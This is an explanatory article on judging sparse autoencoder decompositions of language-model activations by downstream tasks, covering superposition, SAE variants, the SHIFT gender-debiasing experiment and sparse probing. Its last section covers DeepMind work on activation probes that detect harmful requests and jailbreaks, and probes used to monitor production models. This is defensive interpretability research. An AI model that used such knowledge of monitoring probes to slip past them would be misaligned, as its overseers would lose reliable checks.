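# Judging decompositions of neural network activations by downstream tasks

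## Why decompositions of activations have no answer key

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network is computing. Much of it concerns language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. At each layer, a language model has an activation vector for every token, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers use as input. The raw numbers mean little to a person, so researchers try to rewrite each vector as a combination of simpler parts, ideally parts that someone could name, such as "this text is French" or "this is computer code". This is called a decomposition, and the full set of available parts is its dictionary.

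Different dictionaries can rebuild the same vectors, and nobody has a list of the parts that the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, point out that researchers cannot check a dictionary against the "true" features, because finding those features is why they built the dictionary. One way round this is to judge a dictionary by what people can do with it, such as detecting or removing a concept, changing one fact without disturbing others, or steering what the model writes.

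### Directions and superposition

Some neurons, which are single entries of the activation vector, represent one concept each. It would be most convenient if all neurons did, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they can infer very little about the text from knowing that it is active.

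The usual explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In this account, a feature, roughly a property of the input, corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of values across all the neurons. When a feature is present, the network adds some amount of its pattern to the activation vector, and the patterns of different features add up. A feature's direction need not line up with any neuron. There can also be more features than dimensions, provided some of their directions overlap, and this is called superposition.

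Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. French text has the direction (1, 0), computer code has (−0.5, 0.87), and any mention of a dog has (−0.5, −0.87), so the directions are 120 degrees apart. At strength 2, with rounding, French text produces the vector (2, 0), code produces (−1, 1.73), and a dog produces (−1, −1.73). The first neuron's value changes in all three cases, so it is polysemantic. In each case, we can still recover the feature and its strength by multiplying the vector entry by entry with each direction, adding up the products, and replacing negative totals with zero. For (2, 0), the totals are 2, −1 and −1, which become 2, 0 and 0, meaning that only French text is present, at strength 2.

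When features occur together, the same procedure can give the wrong strengths. French text and code, each at strength 2, give (1, 1.73), from which the procedure reads a strength of only 1 for each. All three features together give (0, 0), the same as a text with none of them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this arrangement in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and note that no decoder could tell those last two cases apart.

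So a network benefits from overlapping its features when they are sparse, that is, absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks trained to pass five features through two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A space with n dimensions can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

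It is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents it as one. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Shi and colleagues point out that two neurons are both polysemantic if two features lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to them, even though those directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found polysemantic neurons in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition.

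### Sparse autoencoders

If features do outnumber neurons, a dictionary needs more directions than the vector has entries. Conventional methods such as principal component analysis cannot supply that many. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) can. It is a small network that researchers train, without labels, on activation vectors collected from the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

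$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constant vectors $b$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation value of one latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Those columns are the dictionary, and the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with up to 131,072 latents, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

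Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activation values (their L1 norm), weighted by $\lambda$. Researchers want a small L0, the average number of latents active on one token, because a person can make sense of twenty active latents more easily than two thousand. But L0 is a count, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and researchers penalize the L1 norm instead. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that this penalty depends on how strongly latents fire as well as how many do, which harms the reconstruction. Training could also lower the penalty by scaling the latents down and the dictionary's directions up, so researchers usually fix the length of the directions.

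Several variants deal with these problems in different ways.

- The ReLU SAE is the original design, with the encoder and loss just given.
- The TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token, so researchers set L0 directly.
- The BatchTopK SAE, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, which lets one token use more latents than another.
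- The JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes anything below it, leaves anything above it unchanged, and penalises L0 itself.
- The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after the Russian dolls, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to rebuild the vector without the latents outside it.

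### Reconstruction at a given L0

For a fixed design and dictionary size, a lower L0 generally means a worse reconstruction. The standard way to compare SAEs has therefore been to plot one against the other and prefer the design that reconstructs best at each L0. Researchers measure reconstruction either by squared error or by a score called loss recovered, which tests whether the language model still works when the rebuilt vector replaces the original:

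$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Each H is the model's error in predicting the next token (its cross-entropy loss). $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the error of the untouched model, $H^*$ is the error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation vector, and $H_0$ is the error when the vector is set to zero. If the three values are 2.5, 3.0 and 12.5, the score is 9.5/10, or 95 percent.

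That example also shows how the score can overstate an SAE's quality. Setting a whole activation vector to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained scored 98.2 percent, yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget. Makelov and colleagues preferred to replace the vector with its average instead of zero, and scores computed in these two ways are not comparable.

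Even with a better baseline, a dictionary could score perfectly on reconstruction and L0 and still be worthless. In *SAEBench*, a benchmark that scores SAEs on eight measures, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case, a dictionary of unlimited size with one active latent per token. It can hold a direction for every way an activation vector could point, so the SAE can rebuild any vector by picking the matching direction and scaling it to the right length. Reconstruction is perfect and L0 is 1, the lowest useful value, but the dictionary is only a lookup table. A French sentence about dogs and a French sentence about cats would activate different latents, with nothing to show that both are French. Gao and colleagues made the same point a year earlier and called the resulting SAE "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Karvonen and colleagues conclude that reconstruction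 at a given L0 is a necessary but not sufficient test of an SAE.

The pressure that acts on an SAE of unlimited size also acts on ordinary dictionaries. The earlier vector (1, 1.73) arose from French text and code at strength 2 each. A dictionary with a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), can rebuild it from that direction alone, at strength 2. This activates one latent instead of two and lowers the L1 penalty from 4 to 2. By both measures, the SAE does better with a latent for "French and code" than with the two features that generated the vector. Bussmann and colleagues call this composition and describe two related distortions. In feature splitting, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a latent for punctuation, so the dictionary no longer represents the general concept. In feature absorption, a general latent remains but doesn't fire on cases that a more specific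 latent covers. For example, a latent for words that start with E fires on all of them except "elephant", which has its own latent.

Such errors are easy to spot in synthetic data, where the true features are known. Bussmann and colleagues generated vectors from a small tree of features in 20 dimensions and trained an ordinary SAE with as many latents as features. The latent for a parent feature failed to activate whenever one of that feature's children was active. A Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree almost perfectly, though its nested design gives it an obvious advantage on nested data.

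An SAE can explain most of the variance in its data and still miss nearly all of the directions the data was built from. Shi and colleagues report a test in which Korznikov and colleagues built data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries of 3,200 latents on it. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. TopK SAEs found 99.9 percent of the directions in the same kind of data, so it was possible to recover them. Distinguishing these outcomes required the list of true directions, and no such list exists for a language model.

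### The network's own features, or useful ones

Researchers have not even settled what the list would contain. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They used the third, but admitted it was slightly circular and warned against committing to a definition too early.

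Work on decompositions has two aims, and a method can achieve one without the other. The first is to find the network's own features. On this view a correct decomposition exists whether or not anyone has a use for it, and an SAE is an attempt to recover it. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", but some of their results pointed towards the first answer. They trained two small models that differed only in their random starting point, and a latent for Arabic script in one had a close counterpart in the other, with a correlation of 0.91 between their activations. This is evidence that some latents reflect more than the accidents of one training run, although they had picked this latent partly because it was easy to analyse. They also conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would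 return an idealised set of "true features". The lookup table makes this hard to accept as it stands, because with unlimited room the sparsest dictionary that reconstructs everything is the uninformative one. Some criterion other than reconstruction and sparsity would have to pick out the true set.

The other aim is to find features that are useful for a task. Gao and colleagues write that the end goal is "to find features useful for applications", and that the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity matters only as a means to that. Finding such features does not settle whether they are the ones the network itself uses. A latent may let someone change a model's behaviour even though its direction mixes several things that the network represents separately. Conversely, Shi and colleagues stress that recovering a direction does not by itself establish how the network uses it.

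Researchers developed several tests of usefulness over about a year. In May 2023 Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained classifiers that each used only k neurons, and with them located more than 100 properties, such as French text or Python code, in seven language models. In March 2024 Marks, Rager and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied SAE latents to a classifier of professions that had come to rely on gender. A person inspected the latents behind its decisions and switched off those that looked irrelevant. Two months later Makelov and colleagues used labels to build a supervised dictionary for one narrow task, completing sentences in which one named person gives something to another, and compared SAEs with it. The SAEs found interpretable features but gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionary did. In June Gao and colleagues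 assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and measured how well the single best latent could predict each answer, though they conceded that this "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". In 2025 SAEBench collected versions of several of these tests. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to merge its scores into one number, because users want different things from an SAE and any weighting would be arbitrary.

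## What it means for a decomposition to be adequate for a task

When Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, they reported that the best SAE "varies depending on the specifics of the downstream task". So it is incomplete to say that a dictionary is good, and naming a task doesn't complete it. A full claim specifies:

- the dictionary
- the task
- the procedure for choosing and using latents, including which labels people may consult, how many latents they may touch and what they do to them
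- the measure that turns the result into a number
- the standard of success that the number has to meet

Write $M(D, T, P)$ for the score on measure $M$ when someone applies procedure $P$ to dictionary $D$ on task $T$. The dictionary is adequate for the task, relative to that procedure, that measure and a standard $s$, if

$$M(D, T, P) \ge s$$

in nearly all uses of that kind. One lucky run is not enough. A change to any of the five parts can turn a success into a failure.

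### A profession classifier that relies on gender

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by reading a small language model's activations on short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could score perfectly by using gender alone. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, it got the profession right 61.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In their repair, which they called SHIFT, a person chose 55 latents to ablate.

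The table compares it with some alternatives. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups (male professors, female professors, male nurses, female nurses).

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen by a person | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 89.0 |
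| 55 latents ablated, chosen using labels from the balanced set | 88.5 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using labels from the balanced set | 75.5 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0 | 91.9 |

The comparison between ways of choosing latents depends on the measure. Profession accuracy is the same whether a person chooses the latents or a program chooses them with the help of labels, but worst-group accuracy is 13 points higher when a person chooses.

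Whether a decomposition is adequate depends just as much on the standard it has to meet. SHIFT without retraining succeeds if the aim is to improve on the original classifier, but not if the aim is to match a classifier trained on balanced data or to get at least 80 percent right in every group. Adding a step that retrains the classifier on the same biased data is enough to match the balanced-data classifier's profession accuracy and to reach 80 percent accuracy in the worst group. If the procedure allowed balanced, labelled data, there would be little reason to use a dictionary, since anyone with such data could train on it directly.

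Results can also depend on choices that are easier to overlook, such as how many latents to ablate. SAEBench includes an automated version of this experiment, and Karvonen and colleagues report its results for 20 ablated latents because a person could inspect about that many by hand. The differences between SAE designs look similar for any number from 5 to 50, but this pattern does not hold at 500.

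There are also two ways to write an edit back into the model, because an SAE does not rebuild a vector exactly. One is to replace the vector with the edited reconstruction, which also discards whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. The other is to add only the change to the original vector:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(f' - f(x))$$

Here $f'$ is the list of activation values after the edit. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the first way mixes the effects of the edit and the reconstruction error. Karvonen and colleagues use the second way, which keeps the error, when they test concept removal. But they use the first way in RAVEL, a test of changing one fact about a city or a person, because keeping the error often lowered the RAVEL score by about 0.02.

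Single neurons also form a dictionary, but a worse one for this task. Ablating 55 of them raised profession accuracy to only 75.5 percent, even though Marks and colleagues used labels to choose them. The researchers also tried SHIFT's own procedure on neurons, but abandoned the attempt because they could interpret almost none of them and so had no basis for deciding which to ablate.

Gender is a nuisance only because Marks and colleagues wanted a profession classifier. For someone who wanted to infer gender, the same edit would defeat the purpose, since it cut the classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 87.4 to 54.0 percent. A dictionary could be adequate for one of these tasks and not the other, for example if it had a few clean latents for gender but spread each profession over hundreds. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar reversal with language. One system removes language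 information from its text representations so that a search can match documents across languages, while other researchers strengthen the same kind of information to make a model answer in a chosen language.

### Parker's account of scientific models

The idea of judging a tool by whether it is adequate for a task comes from the philosophy of science, where *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) gives the most developed account of it. Scientists usually already know that a model is false in places, because it simplifies and idealises, so there is little point in testing whether it is true. Parker proposes instead testing the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a given purpose.

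Parker distinguishes success in a single instance from reliability in a type of use. One of her examples is a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane, used to predict whether the water at certain places on the US coast will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. The model is adequate in the stronger sense of being reliable if forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, using their usual methods in their usual conditions, would very likely get this right whenever they used it. One correct forecast shows only that the model was adequate that time. Parker treats fitness for purpose as the same notion with degrees added. If a purpose can be achieved to a greater or lesser extent, a model is fitter when it reliably achieves more of it.

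On Parker's account, a model must suit its target, user, methodology, background circumstances and purpose together. The five parts of task-relative adequacy adapt this list to benchmarks. The user and methodology become the procedure. The purpose becomes a task, a measure and a standard, because judging a decomposition with a benchmark requires specifying all three first. The task description covers the target (the network under study) and the circumstances (such as the texts it processes). Parker intends her definitions to cover tools other than models, so they apply to a dictionary even if its latents represent nothing that the network uses.

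Parker's first reason for not equating a model's fitness for purpose with its overall accuracy is that accuracy can make a model less useful. A model's equations may be very accurate but so complex that its users cannot find the explanation they want. Modellers also sometimes leave out a process they know is at work, to learn what it contributes.

Her second reason is that researchers can check accuracy one aspect at a time, but often cannot check adequacy that way. A large error in one component does no harm if another component, or a later correction, cancels it. Similarly, an SAE's gender latent is inaccurate if it misses some of its cases, but this need not matter if the procedure also ablates the latents that cover those cases.

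An accurate model should fit good observations wherever anyone tests it, whereas an adequate one may fail when its use changes slightly. Very different models can also serve the same purpose. For example, researchers might learn whether a drug works from experiments on mice or from a simulation of its chemistry, and success with one would not show that it resembled the other.

Parker considers the objection that accurate representation is what really matters, at least in the long run, once computers are fast enough to remove the practical constraints. She agrees that accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but expects some constraints, such as the limits of human understanding, to remain. She also allows that accurate representation can itself be the purpose. Similarly, finding the correct decomposition could be one task among others for a dictionary. Success at that task would be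 hard to measure, because there is no known correct decomposition to compare the result with.

Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor evaluation tool when the people who generate data are not the people who use it. This criticism seems to apply to SAEs too, because many are used by people who did not train them. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, trained more than 200 for other researchers to use. Whoever releases an SAE can test it only on the tasks they think of.

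Some interpretability researchers have reached a similar view. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws on other philosophers of science and describes an interpretability problem by three choices: what to explain, which explanations to consider and how to measure their error. Which choices are correct depends on the purpose of the research, and the framework does not stop researchers from choosing in favour of an explanation they already like. The paper recommends that researchers be able to state their three choices if asked, but they need not write them out formally. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) cites Parker's article, but it is about deep learning models themselves, not decompositions of their activations.

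### What a good score is evidence for

Researchers use the same score to judge whether a dictionary beats a baseline, whether it beats another dictionary, and whether its features are the network's own. In the classifier experiment, these three questions have different answers.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique of the method, supplies a very simple baseline. It deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trains a classifier on what is left. At the language model's layer 1, this classifier reached 93.7 percent on profession and 89.2 percent on the worst group, without an SAE. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5 percent, slightly worse than SHIFT without retraining. But someone who just wanted a good classifier could use layer 1, so the dictionary does not clearly beat the baseline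 on that task. In SHIFT's favour, it is meant for cases where a person discovers the problem by looking through the latents, whereas deleting the gendered words requires already knowing that gender is the problem.

None of this changes the comparison between dictionaries, in which SAE latents did better than neurons. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately kept several tasks on which baselines beat SAEs, because a task can help compare SAEs even if a simpler method beats them all. However, a given test may not rank SAEs reliably. Chanin audited SAEBench's measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should not use the benchmark's automated version of the classifier experiment to evaluate SAEs.

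The experiment also provides very little evidence about the features the language model computes. Ten of the 55 latents came from an SAE on the embedding layer, where each vector depends only on its own token. Ablating those ten alone gave 85.6 percent on profession and 72.3 percent on the worst group, compared with 84 and 58.5 percent for ablating the other 45. A dictionary with latents for words such as "she" and "his" could therefore have produced most of the effect.

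Even an edit deep inside a network can succeed for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction made of two parts. One part tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, and the other can affect the output but is normally inactive. An edit along this direction carries the signal from the first part to the second, so it changes the model's answer through a route the model was not using. Conversely, ablating a feature that a network does use may not change the output if the network has a backup route. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that many incompatible explanations of which algorithm a network runs can pass the same strict causal tests.

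A randomly initialised network has no learned features to find. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on one, and on most measures these did worse than SAEs from the trained version of the same network. But they did better on a test of whether ablating one class's latents leaves classifiers for other classes intact. Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading much into this, because classifiers on the random network start from lower accuracy and the benchmark was built to compare SAEs on a single network. These are good reasons not to blame the test or treat its score as evidence of real features.

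Finding the network's own features does not guarantee beating a baseline. If a network represents gender with a hundred small features, a correct dictionary will contain all hundred, and a procedure that can remove only 20 latents will leave most of them in place. This limit does not affect a method that uses labels to search for one good gender direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly ask for different evidence for different claims. Researchers need well-matched baselines and checks for side effects to show that a feature is useful for controlling a model, and they need to rule out reconstruction error and alternative routes to show that it plays a part in the model's own computation.

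### Practical and diagnostic tasks

When a dictionary does worse than a baseline, how much that matters depends on the purpose of the task. Karvonen and colleagues consider most of SAEBench's tasks practically relevant, but describe some, such as sparse probing and feature absorption, as "diagnostic in nature". A practical task has a result that people want for its own sake, such as removing knowledge of dangerous biology from a model. The result of a diagnostic task is useful only as evidence about the dictionary.

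Sparse probing measures how well one latent, or a handful, can detect a concept such as French text. Researchers impose this limit to learn whether the dictionary has a latent for French. Someone who just needed a French detector could train a linear probe on the whole activation vector instead. The absorption test uses the first letters of words. Researchers can identify these without an SAE, so they can see where a latent should have fired but did not. A dictionary that performs worse than an ordinary probe on such tasks is a poor detector, but it may still have the latents that researchers were testing for.

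The same dataset can serve as a practical task or as a diagnostic test. Marks and colleagues assumed that no labels separating gender from profession were available, a situation that people who build classifiers can face. SAEBench's automated version chooses latents with a probe trained to predict gender. Anyone who could train that probe would probably have easier ways to repair the classifier, so this version works more like a diagnostic test, although Karvonen and colleagues do not list it as one.

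Practical tasks in benchmarks are usually stand-ins as well. The critique of SHIFT argues that researchers should try to separate concepts that matter for safety, such as doing what a person wants and doing what looks good to that person. Parker discusses the same kind of gap between how a model is tested and how it will be used. Scientists cannot wait for a nuclear accident to test a model of how radioactive material would spread, so they test it on other materials in other places. If those places have simple terrain and the reactor site does not, good results are only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor. Gender in a biography is similarly easy because pronouns reveal it, so success at separating it is weak evidence that a dictionary could separate a correct answer from a flattering one.

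## Detecting a concept with a few latents

In k-sparse probing, a classifier has to detect a concept, such as French, from only k latents. Karvonen and colleagues do it in five steps in SAEBench:

1. They run texts with yes-or-no labels, such as French or not French, through the language model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over the tokens of each text.
2. They rank the latents by how much their mean activation differs between positive and negative examples.
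3. They keep the k latents with the largest differences.
4. They fit a linear classifier, which gives each of these latents a weight, adds up the weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold.
5. They report the classifier's accuracy on held-out texts, which played no part in the earlier steps.

The difference in the second step is

$$d_i = |m_i^{+} - m_i^{-}|$$

where $m_i^{+}$ is the mean activation of latent $i$ over the positive examples and $m_i^{-}$ is its mean over the negative ones.

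Suppose half of the training texts are French, and six latents have these mean activations:

| Latent fires on | French texts | Other texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French in general | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Accented letters | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| French recipes | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| French contracts | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Numbers | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Full stops | 9.0 | 8.7 | 0.3 |

The general latent fires on seven French texts in ten. It misses recipes (two in ten French texts) and contracts (one in ten) because they have their own latents, as in feature absorption. With k = 1, the classifier has only the general latent. If ten French and ten other held-out texts follow the same pattern, the classifier gets seven of the French texts and all ten others right, for an accuracy of 85 percent. With k = 5, it has every latent in the table except the one for full stops. It can give weight to the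 latents for French, recipes and contracts, ignore the other two, and get all 20 texts right.

The SAE's training used no labels, so high accuracy at k = 1 suggests that the SAE learned a separate latent for the concept. High accuracy at a large k is much weaker evidence of this, because the classifier can combine information from many latents. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) shows the difference in a model that predicts protein structure. The best single latent for strands, a common shape in protein chains, had an F1 score of 0.51, against 0.82 for an ordinary probe on the raw activations. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right.) But across all the shapes tested, a probe that could use every latent recovered about 97 percent of the ordinary probe's score, so the SAE had kept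 the information but spread it across multiple latents.

SAEBench has 35 such tasks, which cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Karvonen and colleagues try k = 1, 2 and 5 and concentrate on 1. Every SAE clearly beat a baseline that applied the same procedure to single entries of the activation vector. The baseline scored 65 percent in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The test separated SAEs from one another much less well, since their scores fell in a narrow range whatever the design, size or L0. The original ReLU design had the best score at k = 1, at an L0 above 200, although it did worse than the other designs on most of the benchmark.

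### High scores from poor latents

The larger a dictionary is, the more likely it is to contain a latent that fits the labels by luck. Suppose there are 16 labelled texts, eight of them French, and each latent fires at random on half of all texts. The probability that a given latent fires on exactly the French texts is 1 in 65,536 (2 to the power of 16), so a dictionary of 65,536 such latents contains, on average, one perfect detector. On new texts, it would be right half the time. SAEBench uses 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples per task, which is enough to rule out most of these lucky fits, but a handful of examples is not.

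In a very large dictionary, some latents will correlate with French even if training did nothing to isolate it, and they will still detect French in held-out texts. Larger dictionaries generally scored better in the test by Gao and colleagues, but the test counts only the best latent for each task, so some of that improvement could come just from having more latents to choose from. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with random baselines to measure how much of their performance comes from training.

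The ranking step can also pick the wrong latent. If the full-stop latent in the example averaged 32 on French texts and 29 on others, its difference of 3 would put it first, even if its activation varied too much between texts to separate the two groups. With k = 1, the classifier would use only that latent. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their own SAE probes and note that adjusting for each latent's scale improves results when k is below 32, which includes every k in SAEBench.

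### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* whether latents help when the only goal is the best detector. An ordinary probe can use any direction in activation space, so when examples are few or unreliable, it may fit patterns that hold only in the training data. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should do this less often.

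The study used 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks range from easy, such as detecting whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B and its activation vector at the last token of each text. The SAE probes were logistic regressions (linear classifiers that output a probability) on the top 16 or 128 latents of SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The baselines were five methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

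Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who trains probes with every available method, keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data, and applies it to test data. They did this once with the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. The change in test AUC measures how much adding SAE probes helps the practitioner. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach, with each method as an arrow.

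Picking winners by test score rather than validation score favoured SAEs by luck for a while. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the paper's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, reports that SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. Once Subhash and Josh chose the method by validation score, they could no longer reliably pick the winner.

Validation data is unreliable when its labels are wrong or the test data is of a different kind. In those two conditions, the paper compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

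| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced examples | Selected on 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 percent of training labels flipped | No better than logistic regression |
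| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

SAE probes had many chances to improve the results, because the selection procedure chose them on up to 40 datasets in the harder conditions. It chose them that often partly because ties went to the SAE probe, and most methods had perfect validation scores when there were very few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that adding several SAE probes at once makes the procedure more likely to pick one that scored well by chance. But when they compared the best SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the SAE probe also did worse on average. They repeated every test except the one on shifted data on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and the results were similar.

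The most informative failure was on shifted data, where a latent that detected "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99) reached only 0.64 on French translations of the test texts. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. It was a latent for some English words, which testing only in English could not have revealed. Removing latents that looked irrelevant helped on two of the three datasets tested, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

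Results that favour SAEs often depend on the baseline. Bricken and others at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones on a dataset about biological weapons when both took the maximum of each value over all tokens. This pooling suits latents, which are mostly zero, but works poorly on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tried it on 60 of their datasets. The share of the time that SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent when the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

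Gallifant and others (2025) also found that SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes. Their SAE probes used all the latents, pooled across tokens, and converted each to a yes or no with a threshold. They compared these only with ordinary probes on a single token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that pooling may not explain the whole disagreement, since the two studies also used different classifiers and different sets of latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tested thresholding on their own data and found that it made SAE probes worse.

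### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also published negative results in 2025. They wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about, so they chose detecting whether a user is asking a chat model for something harmful. Two things made this difficult: jailbreaks, which are text that tricks a model into complying, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. For the shifted test, they used different datasets, two jailbreaks absent from training, and new kinds of harmless request. They expected SAE probes to have an advantage on this test, because a few well-chosen latents should capture the concept and leave out patterns peculiar to the training data.

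The ordinary linear probe instead generalized better than the probes on SAE latents. On the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, it had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes on single latents could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and were almost perfect on new examples of the same kind, but they did worse on the shifted data. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

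The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so SAE probes could hardly have beaten it. Smith and colleagues would have been encouraged if SAE probes had come close while working differently. A second experiment gives stronger evidence against the SAE. They trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector, which removes the limit on the number of latents. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original vectors on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on shifted data. So the SAE had discarded information that the probe needed to generalise.

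Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's features, in which case even a perfect SAE would have performed poorly. The SAEs may also have learned the relevant features badly or missed some. Or misleading patterns may have latents as clean as those for useful patterns, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to select the useful latents.

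The team decided to deprioritise basic research on SAEs. It called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also cited Kantamneni and colleagues, a failure to remove knowledge with SAEs, and the poor results of SAEs on AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection. It still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling model behaviour. The team was struck by how well the linear probes did, and suggested using them for monitoring that takes little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses linear and attention-based probes on the activations of Google's main models for this kind of monitoring.

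### Would a better dictionary win?

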